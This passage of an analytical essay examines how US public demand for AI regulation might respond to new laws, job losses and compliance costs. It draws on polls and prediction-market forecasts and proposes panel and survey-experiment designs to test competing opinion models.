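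**Large job losses.** *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Navigator Research found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt economically secure. Heavy job losses would probably keep the drift near its high case, unless most of the anger led to demands for something other than AI rules.

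Visible compliance costs could reduce support for AI regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. But losing that lead would feel remote to most people, and they might be less willing to accept a chatbot they used every day disappearing or doubling in price. If 10% of Americans switched from wanting more regulation to wanting less, net support would fall by 20 points, compared with 10 points if they simply became satisfied with the current amount.

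If only 11% of people have heard of a law that tightens AI rules, the law lowers net support for regulation by only 3 points, and a year of upward drift more than cancels that. Net support would then rise even though the rules had tightened, and commentators might conclude that regulation had made the public want more of it. This result would count against the thermostatic model only if a survey had also shown that people knew about the law.

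Public opinion would also depend on what the law contains. When Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies. Another 17% trusted none of the options. A law built around outside audits might therefore satisfy more people than one that let companies certify themselves, but some people would probably not trust any version.

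### How earlier forecasts of AI opinion fared

Forecasters have mostly predicted attention to AI or feelings about it, rather than demand for rules. Their record is still useful because they have tended to overestimate how fast public concern would grow.

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, estimated 1.15% in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, which was closer but still nearly twice the outcome.

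These forecasters were about right on most technical benchmarks and predicted only half of the leading companies' actual revenue, so they had not overrated AI itself. Some of those who forecast the most public concern expected job losses and safety worries to increase it. They seem to have assumed that the public would react to AI progress about as quickly as they did. That is a reason to take the low case for drift seriously, even though AI is still advancing fast.

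Forecasts for later years predict larger changes. Metaculus also asks what share of Americans will name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* gave an estimate of 11.7% from 96 forecasters, and Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) gave 19.3% from 136. By comparison, 12% of Americans named immigration in July 2026, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). Technology got 1% in April and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July.

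Navigator's figure of 21% for AI in October isn't directly comparable with Gallup's, because Navigator's respondents choose from a list, while Gallup asks an open question. The same difference makes one forecast hard to judge. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by 2028. He later wrote that, if one survey was to be taken seriously, AI had already passed abortion and his forecast had failed. A commenter on Manifold's market *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* objected that people may pick AI from a list because it sounds important, and that perhaps 1% would name it unprompted.

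Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has given a 66% chance that AI will be among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election (*Will AI be among the top 5*). The market depends on how many people call an issue extremely or very important, so it could resolve "yes" even if hardly anyone names AI in answer to Gallup's open question.

Traders also expect opinion of AI to stay negative. In Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, they put the chance that more Americans will see drawbacks than benefits in YouGov's last poll of 2026 at about 86%. In Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup*, they gave a 33% chance that the share of Americans who think AI does more good than harm would rise from 12% to at least 13% in 2026. Gallup has since found that negative views grew in every age group. Among adults under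 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year.

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that scores its own predictions, had forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. It counted this as partly right because critics of data centres had won primaries, but it went to press before the November results.

### Tests that could separate the views

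Pollsters who want to compare New York and Illinois with states that have no such law have only a few weeks to conduct a first round of interviews before the two laws take effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has shown that re-interviewing the same people is practical. In June and July it reached 1,241 of the 1,330 adults it had surveyed about AI in the spring, or 93%. But only about 125 members of a national panel that size would live in New York or Illinois, so pollsters would need a separate, much larger sample from those two states.

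The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' changes in net support is:

margin = 1.96 × √( 4 × D × V × (1 − ρ) / n )

Here n is the number of people in each group, V is the variance of their answers (0.29 at YouGov's latest figures), D is the adjustment for weighting (1.67 in Annenberg's panel) and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If pollsters survey new people each time, ρ is zero and they need about 3,000 people in each group for a margin of 5 points. If they survey the same people again and ρ is 0.6, they need about 1,200 in each group.

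That may still be too few. If only 11% of New Yorkers hear about their law, the expected effect is about 3 points. The most likely result is then no visible difference, which would fit all three views. New York's governor also signed the law a year before it takes effect, so anyone who reacted to the signing will have done so by the first interview.

Asking respondents whether they know about the law would make the comparison more informative. A survey could list several laws, including one that does not exist, and ask which are in force in the respondent's state. Answers about the invented law would show how many people were guessing. Analysts could then take the people who learned of the real law between the two interviews and compare each person's demand for rules before and after. People who follow politics closely would still learn of the law sooner, so this comparison needs a similar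 group in the other states.

Pollsters should also ask everyone whether they support the main duties in the law, without saying whether those duties are already in force. If demand for more regulation falls while support for the duties holds steady, people are probably satisfied. If both fall, people are disappointed with the law or worry less about AI. If both rise, living under the rules may have made people want more of them, though an alarming event could have the same effect.

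A survey experiment would be quicker and cheaper. Researchers could randomly divide New Yorkers into three groups. The first would read a short, accurate account of what the law already requires. The second would read something of equal length about AI that mentions no law, because reading about AI risks might increase demand for rules. The third would read nothing. All three would then say whether AI should be more or less regulated. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 6 points. If the law satisfied a third of the people who want more regulation, the difference would be about 26 points.

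The AI Policy Institute's data centre questions are similar, since they kept the wording of the ban the same and changed only the rules in the alternative. But the institute appears to have asked the same voters both versions instead of assigning them at random, and the safeguards it described were hypothetical. An experiment about a real law would show whether people respond to policy once they know about it, but not how many would learn of the law on their own. Researchers should contact the same people again a month later to see whether the effect lasts.

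### Results that would count against each view

The thermostat model would be in serious doubt if New Yorkers who had just read an accurate description of their state's AI law, and believed it would work, wanted as much additional regulation as everyone else. It would also be in serious doubt if Congress passed a strict law that most Americans had heard of and net support for AI regulation then rose as fast as before. Quinnipiac University's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives is a reasonable proxy for the total amount of regulation people want, provided it is named beforehand. If the share expecting more harm stayed flat while demand for additional rules rose, supporters of the model could not explain the rise by saying that people now wanted a higher total.

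The fairest test of feedback theory is a rule that people encounter often, such as labels on chatbots. If a state required such labels and most residents noticed them, but three years later support for labelling had changed no more there than in states without the rule, that would be evidence against feedback where it should be strongest. A null result for audits of frontier developers would be much weaker evidence, because few people would have noticed the audits.

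If events and parties are the main influences on public opinion, a new law by itself will hardly change demand for regulation. This view would be wrong if demand fell by 8 points or more after a federal law, in both parties and mainly among people who had heard of the law, during months without a large change in AI news. A serious accident that dominated the news for weeks but changed neither demand for regulation nor support for a ban would also count against it.
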